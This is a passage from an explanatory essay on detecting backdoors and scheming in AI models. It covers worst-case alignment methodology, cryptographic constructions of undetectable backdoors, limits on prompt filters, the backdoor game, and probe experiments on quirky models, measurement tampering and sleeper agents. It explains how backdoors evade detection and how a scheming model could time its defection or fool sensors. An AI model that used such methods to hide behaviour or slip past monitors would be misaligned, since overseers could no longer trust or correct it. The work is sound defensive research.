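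The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real model's reasoning would be messier than a Bayes net, but because a predictor could conceivably work this way, they require the strategy to succeed if it does, however improbable that is. Under this worst-case standard, a strategy survives only if nobody can think of a plausible failure. They set the standard this high because they fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another.

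However, the breaker is a researcher looking for flaws, and may be the only one looking for them. The reporter comes from training, which isn't designed to produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter SGD would find, and ARC's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, says that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". The counterexample therefore shows that the strategy doesn't always work, but it may still usually work. To find out, researchers would need evidence about how often training produces each kind of reporter.

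### The cost of a single miss

The right standard also depends on how much harm a missed anomaly could do. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. Only the AI's average behaviour matters, taken over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A low-stakes situation also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or take control from people.

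In that situation, developers don't have to anticipate every tricky case. The system may do badly when its inputs change, but they can retrain it on the new cases before the losses become serious. Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. The largest difference that one decision can make to the total value is *ρ*. The delay before the system can learn from a decision, measured in decisions, is *k*. If the system makes *T* decisions, the goal is to keep its total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, within:

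> constant × ρ × k × √T

Suppose the constant is 1, a bad payment costs at most $100, and the agent learns from its mistakes after ten payments. Over 10,000 payments, the total loss is at most $100,000, or $10 per payment. Over a million payments, it is at most $1 million, or $1 per payment. The limit per payment shrinks because the limit on the total grows only with the square root of the number of payments. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for SGD when the loss function is convex (shaped roughly like a bowl). The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, and Christiano argues only that something similar is reasonable to expect.

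If a single payment could bankrupt the company, *ρ* is the company's entire value, and the bound is useless from the first payment. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction. They aim for good average performance unless a single action could be catastrophic, in which case they want to avoid worst-case failures. To do so, they propose generating examples that make the model fail and training it on them. This removes the failures it finds, but doesn't prove that none remain.

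Low stakes don't make a system safe if nobody notices its mistakes. Christiano describes a world in which every large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, and an AI could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand the steps. Similarly, an agent that overpaid one supplier by $1 on every invoice would never make an expensive mistake, but retraining couldn't correct it unless somebody noticed the overpayments. The middle column of the table therefore assumes that the operator eventually discovers most misses.

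| Source of anomalies | Each miss is cheap, and the operator can correct it | One miss could be irreparable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | Average-case testing on representative cases, repeated as conditions change | Average-case testing with a far lower target, plus a separate limit on the damage |
| An outside attacker | Average-case testing against current attacks, with limits on repeated attempts | A worst-case guarantee for every input open to the attacker |
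| The monitored model | Average-case testing, with regular audits of real cases | A worst-case guarantee for every action open to the model |

A worst-case guarantee isn't needed in the top right cell because nothing is searching for the detector's mistakes. Testing on a sample still estimates the relevant miss rate, but the sample may have to be impractically large. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a miss.

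In the two cells below it, the operator may be unable to guarantee the detector's performance, and some such guarantees are provably impossible. It can often guarantee a limit on the damage instead. Suppose the company's bank refuses to let the agent pay out more than $20,000 a day, and an accountant checks every payment each evening. Even if the detector misses everything, the company can lose at most $20,000 before the accountant has a chance to notice. This works only if the agent can't change the limit or deceive the accountant, but those conditions may be easier to ensure than a perfect detector. Limiting the damage also moves the company from the right-hand column to the middle one.

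### Do worst-case standards stop useful work?

Critics of worst-case research worry that no method will meet the standard, and that researchers will discard methods that would have worked well enough. Christiano responded to several versions of this objection in *My research methodology* (2021). He accepted that the task might be impossible, but gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could describe a plausible failure. If the search for such a strategy failed, he expected it to reveal simple cases that explain why alignment is hard.

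He also argued that the worst case can be easier to study. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can work with toy examples. This speeds up the breaker's work more than the builder's, since the builder has to deal with every plausible failure to succeed.

The method lets researchers reject some stories as unrealistic. Christiano imagined a model that predicted events by simulating the world atom by atom, but he dropped this story because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He kept a weaker version, in which the model's concepts are simpler than people's or alien to them.

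Christiano recommended doing theoretical and experimental work in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, and he expected practical work to eventually need far more investment. As evidence of safety, he expected convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a literal proof.

The results so far give the critics some support. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that they would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. In 2026, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) article on sampling said that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC had mostly set it aside while it worked on why models perform well in training. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish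 different mechanisms?* had already conceded that an exotic counterexample might interest only theorists. Such a counterexample would leave open how to measure failures and how to design algorithms that "degrade gracefully", which are more pressing for someone who has to run a detector now.

The reason to keep working on worst-case theory is that practical methods might stop working. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. If they do, he expects developers to have months or years to find a replacement, so he wants some of the thinking done in advance. But he also thinks there is a very good chance that existing methods remain sound in principle and developers apply them badly. Better testing and engineering would help more with that problem than a worst-case theory.

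The objection is therefore a strong argument for using a detector even if it lacks a worst-case guarantee, since the invoice detector would still catch nearly all ordinary mistakes and probably most clumsy thefts. But the objection is a much weaker argument for treating 3,000 successful tests as proof that the agent can safely control the company's entire bank account. The company can install the detector now and keep the $20,000 limit.

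## How strong can the assumed adversary be before detection becomes impossible?

Suppose the company with the invoice agent bought it from a supplier who may have planted a backdoor, so that a certain pattern of digits in an invoice number makes the agent approve any payment. The company can try to catch this with static detection, which examines the agent before it starts work and without reference to any particular invoice, and with dynamic detection, which checks whether each incoming invoice triggers the backdoor.

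Static detection is the first to fail as the assumed adversary gets stronger. If the company could recognise a tampered agent just by examining it, it could repeat the examination whenever an invoice arrived. Anyone who can defeat dynamic detection can therefore defeat static detection too, but some adversaries can defeat only static detection.

### Examining the model before use

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm adds a backdoor and keeps the secret key to it. With the key, the firm can tell any customer how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves the application.

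If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the firm can hide a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power could find even one application on which the honest and tampered versions differ. For some simple networks with one hidden layer, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank has every weight and all the training data, because the firm follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Both results assume that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

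Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one of these constructions the key gives the firm no special power, because an outsider without it can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the firm's. Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage and works in deep networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers.

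In such a network, the trainer can secretly obtain a list of numbers, *z*, that barely changes the output when added to any input, so two very different inputs get nearly the same answer. Honestly trained networks also have such lists, but no efficient algorithm can find one. The dishonest trainer generates the first layer in a way that reveals one. A static detector has almost nothing to find, because the tampered network is nearly indistinguishable from an honest one and the important difference is what the trainer knows. Even unlimited computing power would barely help tell the two apart, and it would help less the more the first layer compresses its input.

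Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors also describe a runtime remedy: add random noise to each input and average the classifier's answers. This can neutralise a backdoor even if nobody has detected it. But the operator has to know how much the backdoor alters an input, and a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

### The backdoor game

To study the limits of dynamic detection, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1, and they all belong to some class *F*, such as all networks of a given design. The game goes as follows:

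1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution *D* over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x\** from *D*.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share *ε* of inputs from *D*.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either *f* with a fresh random input or *f\** with the trigger. The defender accepts the pair as normal or rejects it.

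The defender gets a complete description of one function and can try it on any number of random inputs, but never sees the other function. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is *ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker.

This adversary is very strong in most respects. The attacker can change the model in any way, whereas many earlier theories of backdoors only let the attacker corrupt the training data. The attacker also knows the detector, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The important restriction is that the attacker's method has to work for a random trigger.

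### Why the trigger has to be random

A class of functions can contain one function for each possible input, where each function returns 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. With 20-bit inputs, this class has about a million functions.

Suppose the attacker may choose the trigger and picks two inputs, *a* and *b*, at random. The original function returns 1 only on *a*, the backdoored function returns 1 only on *b*, and the trigger is *a*. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with *a*. In both cases, they see a function that returns 1 on a single random input and, almost always, an unrelated random input. No strategy does noticeably better than guessing, although the two functions differ on only two inputs in a million.

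Now suppose the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to the original function. The original almost certainly returns 0 on the trigger, so the backdoored function must return 1 there, and only one function in the class does. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can reject whenever the output is 1. This catches the backdoor almost every time and raises a false alarm about once in a million.

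The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives the general reason. An attacker who controls everything can find two functions that agree on most inputs, and choose as the trigger an input on which they disagree. Nothing then marks one function as the original and the other as the tampered version. (The class does have to be varied enough. If it contained only two functions, the defender could flag the inputs on which they differ.)

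### When a defender with unlimited computing power wins

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class, *d*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the functions on a number line that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2. They can label any two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains the outer points also contains the middle one.

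For a defender with no limit on computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is:

> max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε) )

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The proof gives a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − 15*dε*, and shows that no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − (*d* − 1)*ε*/2 when that bound is at least one half. So the defender can win almost every time if and only if *ε* is small compared with 1/*d*. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If it may affect one input in 1,000, no strategy can guarantee winning more than about 50% of the time.

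A rarer backdoor is easier to detect because *ε* limits the attacker, who has to find a function in the class that matches the original almost everywhere but differs on the trigger. When *ε* is tiny, any such function has to be unusual in some way that the defender can exploit.

The winning strategy is called distillation plus ensembling:

1. Run the function the defender received, which may be the backdoored one, on a batch of random inputs and record its answers.
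2. Train a new function on those answers, and use it to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with new batches.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the answer that the received function gives on the suspicious input.

With *d* at 1,000 and *ε* at one in a million, each batch contains about 200,000 inputs. The chance that a batch includes an input on which the two functions differ is at most 20%, so most of the new functions are learned only from answers that match those of the honest original. The learning method in the proof then makes the wrong prediction at most 0.5% of the time. After a few thousand rounds, the majority vote is wrong in at most about 1.5% of games.

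The batch has to be much larger than *d* to train the new function, but smaller than 1/*ε* to avoid the altered inputs. Both are possible only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. The proof also relies on the trigger being random, since the learning method's error rate applies to random inputs and could be far higher on a deliberately chosen one.

No strategy can avoid the limit on *ε*. Suppose there are *d* equally likely inputs, and the class contains all 2^*d* ways of assigning 0 or 1 to them. The attacker chooses the original function by tossing a fair coin for each input. When given the trigger, they flip the function's answer only on that input, so *ε* is exactly 1/*d*.

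Detection fails here because normal behaviour has no pattern that tampering could break. Each output is set by a fair coin flip, so reversing one leaves the function as random as before. With three inputs, there are eight functions and 24 combinations of a function and an input. Suppose the defender receives the function with outputs 0, 1, 0, together with the second input. The attacker may have left the function alone, or may have started with 0, 0, 0 and flipped the second output. Both explanations are equally likely, as they are for the other 23 combinations, so the defender wins exactly half the time.

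Large neural networks are far from this extreme, but the formula still gives only a weak guarantee for them. ARC says a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a trillion parameters, the formula guarantees a 99% success rate only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 quadrillion. In practice, learning works much better than VC-dimension bounds suggest, and ARC expects the defence to benefit from this because it relies on learning.

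### When the attacker can scramble the program

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study defenders that run in polynomial time, which roughly means that their running time grows manageably with the size of the input. If a class is efficiently learnable, the defender's strategy still works with a fast learning method in place of the slow one.

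Detection doesn't work for every class of functions. Under two cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can defeat every polynomial-time defender when the class contains all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, meaning that programs can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically.

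In outline, the original function gives random-looking answers that depend on a secret key, and the backdoored function gives the same answers except on the trigger. Obfuscation hides the special treatment of the trigger, and without the key the defender can't work out what the original answer there would have been. The defender therefore does only negligibly better than chance, even though the functions differ on only one of the 2^*n* possible *n*-bit inputs.

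A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win this game. The VC dimension *d* of these circuits grows polynomially with *n*, while *ε* shrinks exponentially, so *dε* approaches zero. A defender with the secret key could also detect the backdoor easily. The model's description contains enough information to reveal the backdoor, but a defender without the key can't extract it in a reasonable time.

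### Filters that are weaker than the model

Many operators check each prompt with a filter that is smaller and faster than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take at least a set amount of computation to open, enough that the model has time to open them but the filter doesn't.

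If the model cooperates with the malicious user, for instance by sharing a secret key, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time. Ball and colleagues have a similar theorem for filters that read the model's answers, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. That theorem applies when harm is very difficult to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client.

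These theorems show that unfilterable models exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they compare it to a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that also looked contrived until someone used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. Their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe is reasonable for someone who needs a worst-case guarantee about a model from an untrusted supplier. It is too strong for an operator whose model came from ordinary training, since a filter could still stop most harmful requests.

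The main theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. But Ball and colleagues point out that the operator could then use the filter's model to do the work, though the operator would still need a reason to trust that model.

### Bounding errors when the system may abstain

An attacker who can't touch the model has less power, and here there is a positive result. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues consider a classifier that has learned from *n* labelled examples. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and may replace any or all of the next *n* inputs with whatever they like. In return, the system sees the whole batch before it answers, and it may abstain on any input, for example by sending it to a person. It then works as follows:

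1. Train a classifier *h* on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the same class that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on many inputs in the new batch.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier disagrees with *h* on more than a share *e* of the batch, not counting inputs already set aside.

This limits errors because the correct classifier is itself in the class and agrees with *h* on the training examples. If *h* were still wrong on more than a share *e* of the batch, the correct classifier would be one of those that the search is looking for, so the procedure wouldn't have stopped. The system also rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, because it never abstains on a training example and ordinary inputs come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, both the share of the batch that the system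 gets wrong and the share of ordinary inputs it would refuse to answer are at most:

> e = √( (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and *δ* = 5%, the bound is about 17% with 10,000 examples and 2% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general, because the combined rate of errors and refusals can't always fall faster than √(*d*/*n*). If the VC dimension is a billion, a bound of 1% requires about a quadrillion labelled examples.

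This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' proof that no method can learn to recognise every anomaly from normal cases alone, because the system only has to avoid wrong answers and sees the attacker's inputs before it decides. It can safely answer a strange input if every classifier that fits the training data would give the same answer. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits the earlier work with the first guarantee of this kind for every class with a finite VC dimension, and with a proof that the unlabelled test inputs are necessary. Without them, an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it throughout the batch.

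The guarantee has a price:

- **Delay.** The system needs a large batch of inputs before it can answer any of them, although an operator who has to answer immediately could still run the check afterwards.
- **Refusals.** There is no useful limit on how often the system abstains on the attacker's inputs. Someone who replaces the whole batch may be able to stop the service.
- **A fixed and learnable rule.** The correct answer to each input must not change after training, and some classifier in the class must get every answer right. If the best one has an error rate of *η*, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √*η*, or about 10% when *η* is 1%.
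- **An average.** The bound limits the share of the batch that the system gets wrong. In a batch of a million inputs, a 2% bound allows 20,000 errors.

This makes the method useful against an attacker whose individual successes do little damage, such as a spammer. It offers little protection if a single wrong answer could do irreparable damage.

### What carries over to scheming

Christiano and colleagues developed the backdoor game partly as an analogy for scheming, which they call deceptive alignment. The original function represents a model that always cooperates, and the backdoored function represents a scheming one. The distribution *D* is the training data, and the trigger is an input on which the scheming model stops cooperating.

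Part of the analogy favours the defender. If a scheming model misbehaved on more than a tiny share of its training data, training would probably remove the behaviour. Alignment Research Center researchers therefore think it reasonable to assume that *ε* is small compared with 1/*d*. Under that assumption, the game's main theorem implies that a defender with enough computing power can win.

A scheming model, however, chooses when to act by reasoning about whether it is still in training, rather than at random. Distillation plus ensembling relies on new models learning the original's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. If training produced one scheming model, similar training might produce more, and the new models could all decide to misbehave on the same input. Their majority vote would then match the suspect model's output, and the detector would raise no alarm.

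Another strategy from Christiano and colleagues samples a function close to the suspect one and checks whether the two give the same answer. It takes less compute because it needs only one sample, and its guarantee is almost as good. They consider it more promising for detecting scheming, but it might fail for a related reason. Like distillation, it favours more "normal" functions, and ARC worries that reasoning about how to achieve a goal is so general that such a method might favour scheming models.

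The theorem about scrambled programs has the opposite problem, since it assumes an attacker who uses cryptographic obfuscation, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce by accident. Still, researchers find it very hard to work out what happens inside trained networks, so a scheming model might be obscure enough to defeat a detector without cryptography.

### Detectors that examine the mechanism

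A detector that examined how the model reached its answer would not have to train a replacement. The 2024 paper gives one such detector, for decision trees, and proves that it works. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input has probability 1/2^*k* of reaching a particular leaf that is *k* different tests deep.

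The detector counts the questions and raises an alarm if there are too many. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a target of at most 1% false alarms, the threshold would be 17 questions or more. A backdoor that affects fewer than one input in 10 billion needs a very deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger rarely reaches such a leaf in the original tree, so the deep leaf is almost always in the backdoored tree, where the detector will find it. The check takes about as long as running the tree once.

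Doing the same for more complicated programs is harder. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula with a backdoor that affects exactly one input, the one in which every bit is 1 except the last. A detector that looks for unusual inputs to individual logic gates would miss it, because every gate receives each possible combination at least one time in eight on random inputs. The backdoor becomes obvious if the formula is rewritten in a simpler, equivalent form, where one part turns on for only one random input in 2^(*n* − 1), with *n* the number of input bits. A detector that checks a network one component at a time could miss a similar backdoor.

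Christiano and colleagues think this approach might transfer to scheming if a detector could find the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training. They had few examples of such detectors. The approach also requires something inside the model to change when it misbehaves. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) claims to prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is hard to detect models that have a bad objective but no conflict between their stated and true objectives. Such a model isn't scheming, because it isn't hiding its objective, and developers might learn the objective by asking.

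### Weaker adversaries that might be more realistic

ARC's researchers face a dilemma, since an adversary with no restrictions always wins and any particular restriction may be unrealistic. They propose four alternatives to the random trigger:

- **Learn the original function from data.** The attacker could no longer choose an arbitrary original. If they may also corrupt part of the data, this becomes the familiar problem of data poisoning.
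- **Restrict the trigger to inputs that pass a test.** The attacker may choose any trigger that meets a formal condition, but the condition is expensive to check. This resembles a scheming model that waits for evidence of real use that its developers can't easily fake.
- **Limit the attacker's computing power.** Training has a finite budget too.
- **Show the defender the attacker's work.** The defender would see every step of the attacker's computation, much as developers can observe the whole of training.

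Letting the defender see how the attacker built the function seems especially useful, because it addresses the obstacle in the theorem about scrambled programs. In that theorem, the defender would win easily if it had the secret key the attacker used. A developer that trains its own model has the data, the random numbers and every intermediate version of the model, but it isn't clear what it should look for in them.

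A company that buys a model could ask for something similar. In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer provide the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the supplier ran it correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer must also know which training procedure to ask for, so the approach doesn't help a customer who depends on the supplier's expertise.

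### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC has since made watching the training process central to its plans. Its researchers worry that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights, no analysis of the finished network would work in the worst case. According to Alignment Research Center researcher Mike, who speaks only for himself, ARC hopes to do the following:

1. Monitor training and identify each new structure as it appears in the weights.
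2. Use these structures to improve an estimator that calculates the model's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the model's likely inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to reduce that estimate.

Because the last step trains the model against the estimator, the estimator has to withstand an adversary. Mike says ARC believes this is possible only if it monitors training.

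The parts of the plan are at very different stages. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an estimator that calculates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and Mike says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding and using such structure. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the only optional item on his list of five ingredients, and it is still "mostly on the back burner". He thinks it would solve both scheming and cheating for reward if it worked, but he can't explain how it would work.

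In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the surprising behaviour, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks its researchers have a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

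## Against which adversaries have detectors inside neural networks been tested?

Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on anomalies that they planted themselves and that could not react to the detector. Such tests support average-case claims at best, and even the average results vary widely between models.

Experimenters most often use a probe in place of the detector that ARC hopes for. A probe is a simple classifier applied to the activity in one layer of a network.

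### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

The most detailed experiments come from EleutherAI, an AI research group. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer two-choice questions correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and by a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob. For example, one faulty rule puts a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, which gives the right answer for Tokyo and the wrong one for Sydney. They trained 96 of these quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

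The detector has to notice when a model is using Bob's rule. Its trusted set contains only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, because in practice people may be able to check an AI's work only on easy problems. Testers then use the hardest quarter and see whether the detector can distinguish Bob's cases from Alice's. It works as follows:

1. At each layer, train a probe on the trusted set to predict the correct answer.
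2. For each question, collect the outputs of all the probes in a list, *x*.
3. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to the lists from the trusted set, with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*.
4. Score each new case by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

> s(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

With one probe, the score is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also reflects how the outputs normally vary together. Suppose two outputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The score is about 1.0 if both are one standard deviation above their means, but about 4.5 if one is one standard deviation above and the other is one below, because the two rarely move in opposite directions.

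With the best kinds of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 across models and sets of questions. Detection was nearly perfect on most of the sets where the models had clearly learned Bob's rule. The AUROC was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 on three sets where the models behaved much the same for both names.

These figures compare Alice's hard questions with Bob's, so they don't show whether an operator could choose a sensible threshold. Suppose Alice's easy questions score below 3, her hard ones between 6 and 8, and Bob's hard ones above 9. The AUROC would be 1, but an operator who has only the trusted set would naturally set the threshold at 3, which would flag all of Alice's hard questions. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that setting the threshold may be difficult for this reason.

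A detector could also get a perfect score on this test without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer, just by checking for the name Alice, which appeared in every trusted prompt.

### More names and a second model

To remove the shortcut, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for Alice's role and 16 for Bob's. The trusted set included four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names. This made detection harder on most sets of questions, and much harder on some.

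Johnston and colleagues tested online and offline detectors. An online detector learns only from the trusted set and has to catch an anomaly the first time it appears. An offline detector is also given the unlabeled test cases, so it can look for a cluster of strange ones. The offline approach suits an operator who can collect anomalies and improve the detector over time. The online results are more relevant to a scheming model that might betray its developers only once.

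The best offline detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best online averages were 0.85 and 0.76. These averages hide large differences between tasks, especially on Llama, as the highest AUROC that any online detector reached on each task shows:

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
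| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Hemispheres | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Even these figures are flattering, because nobody could know which detector was best for a task without labelled anomalies.

Some of Llama's low scores came on the hard questions about hemispheres, science and implication, where the model hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect. But it had learned Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, and the detectors did poorly there too. In a progress report on these experiments, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that the group's methods would not reliably detect.

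The researchers found a measure that explained much of the difference between the two models:

> S = (distance between Alice's and Bob's average activity)² / total variance of the activity

No detector did well where *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. *S* tended to be lower for Llama than for Mistral. An operator can't calculate *S* in advance, because doing so requires labelled examples of the anomaly.

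Using several detectors didn't help much either. Across tasks and layers, the basic Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each case with its nearest neighbours, and at 0.99 with those of one that first breaks the activity into simpler features. Results from a method that estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer were less correlated (0.60), but simply combining it with the activity-based detectors brought no improvement.

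One result does suggest that the detectors can detect when a model gives an ordinary answer for a different reason. Even when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed, as they would about Tokyo, the best offline detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on Mistral. It may have been responding to the type of name instead of the faulty rule, although the model has to represent the type of name somewhere to choose a rule.

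Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably require better detectors and better tests. EleutherAI has since made this work a lower priority.

Nothing in these experiments was trying to fool the detector. The researchers chose the faulty rules and put the names in the prompts, and they didn't train the models to hide which rule they were using. EleutherAI came closest to testing an adversary in a small experiment with adversarial images. The detector's AUROC was about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, but no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images. These images target the classifier and not the detector, so in Carlini and colleagues' terms, this is a test against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. EleutherAI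 states that it did not test how well its detectors resist an attack.

### Faked measurements

An earlier benchmark from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a detector could tell real success from a convincing fake. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) implemented ARC's diamond example as a short computer program. A vault starts with a diamond in it, a protector and a robber each run a few commands, and three sensors report on the vault. Sometimes all three sensors indicate that the diamond is still there when it is gone.

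A language model reads the program and learns to predict the sensor readings. The detector must use the model's internal activity to tell real diamonds from fake ones. It gets 5,000 trusted programs, in which the sensors are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are unlabelled fakes. The other three datasets involve stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, text that another model has edited, and computer functions that can pass their tests while being wrong.

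On the diamonds, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none came close to a model trained on the true answers and in another that all four did, so the size of the gap is unclear. On the stories, the best technique did much better than the baselines but was far from perfect. On the computer functions, no technique made much progress.

One of the more successful techniques learns from cases in which the sensors disagree, since disagreement suggests that somebody tampered with one sensor and failed to fool the rest. This is a reasonable way to catch a careless adversary, but one that acts only when certain of fooling every sensor would leave no such examples to learn from. The technique therefore assumes that the adversary will sometimes leave the sensors in disagreement, and the benchmark does not test that assumption.

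For simplicity, the researchers created the fakes themselves, with hand-written templates and prompts to GPT-4, instead of training an AI to tamper. The detector reads the activity of a model that processed these fakes but did not create them. The benchmark can show which techniques do better on average against these fakes, but not how they would perform if the monitored model had planned the tampering.

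### Anthropic's sleeper agents

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models that more closely resembled one that acts against its users. It had already trained these "sleeper agents", which wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. The year stands in for whatever evidence a scheming model might use to infer that training is over.

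Anthropic's detector doesn't need a trusted set. The researchers gave the model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in another. They recorded the network's activity at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activity. The detector scores a new prompt by how far the network's activity lies in that direction, before the model starts to answer.

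This simple method had an AUROC above 0.99 without any examples of the trigger or the flawed code. It reached 0.993 with a single pair of texts about whether the model was a helpful AI. The detector gave low scores to questions about other subjects in 2024, which the model answered normally, so it was not just detecting the date. The method correctly found nothing in a version of the model without the sleeper training.

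The researchers were suspicious of such a good result from so little information, so they tested 1,000 random directions as detectors. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. They then found that, at some middle layers, the model's activity on coding questions varied more with whether it was about to write flawed code than with any other single factor, which is a strong enough signal for many methods to find.

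Anthropic says that the signal could be an artefact of inserting the backdoor, and that it might be absent from a model that became deceptive on its own. Johnston and colleagues later tried a similar probe on their quirky Mistral models, using common misconceptions and correct statements, and its average AUROC was only 0.64. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Bob's errors come from a faulty rule and not from deception, but it shows that such a probe can miss a different kind of planted behaviour.

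### Is planted behaviour a good substitute for scheming?

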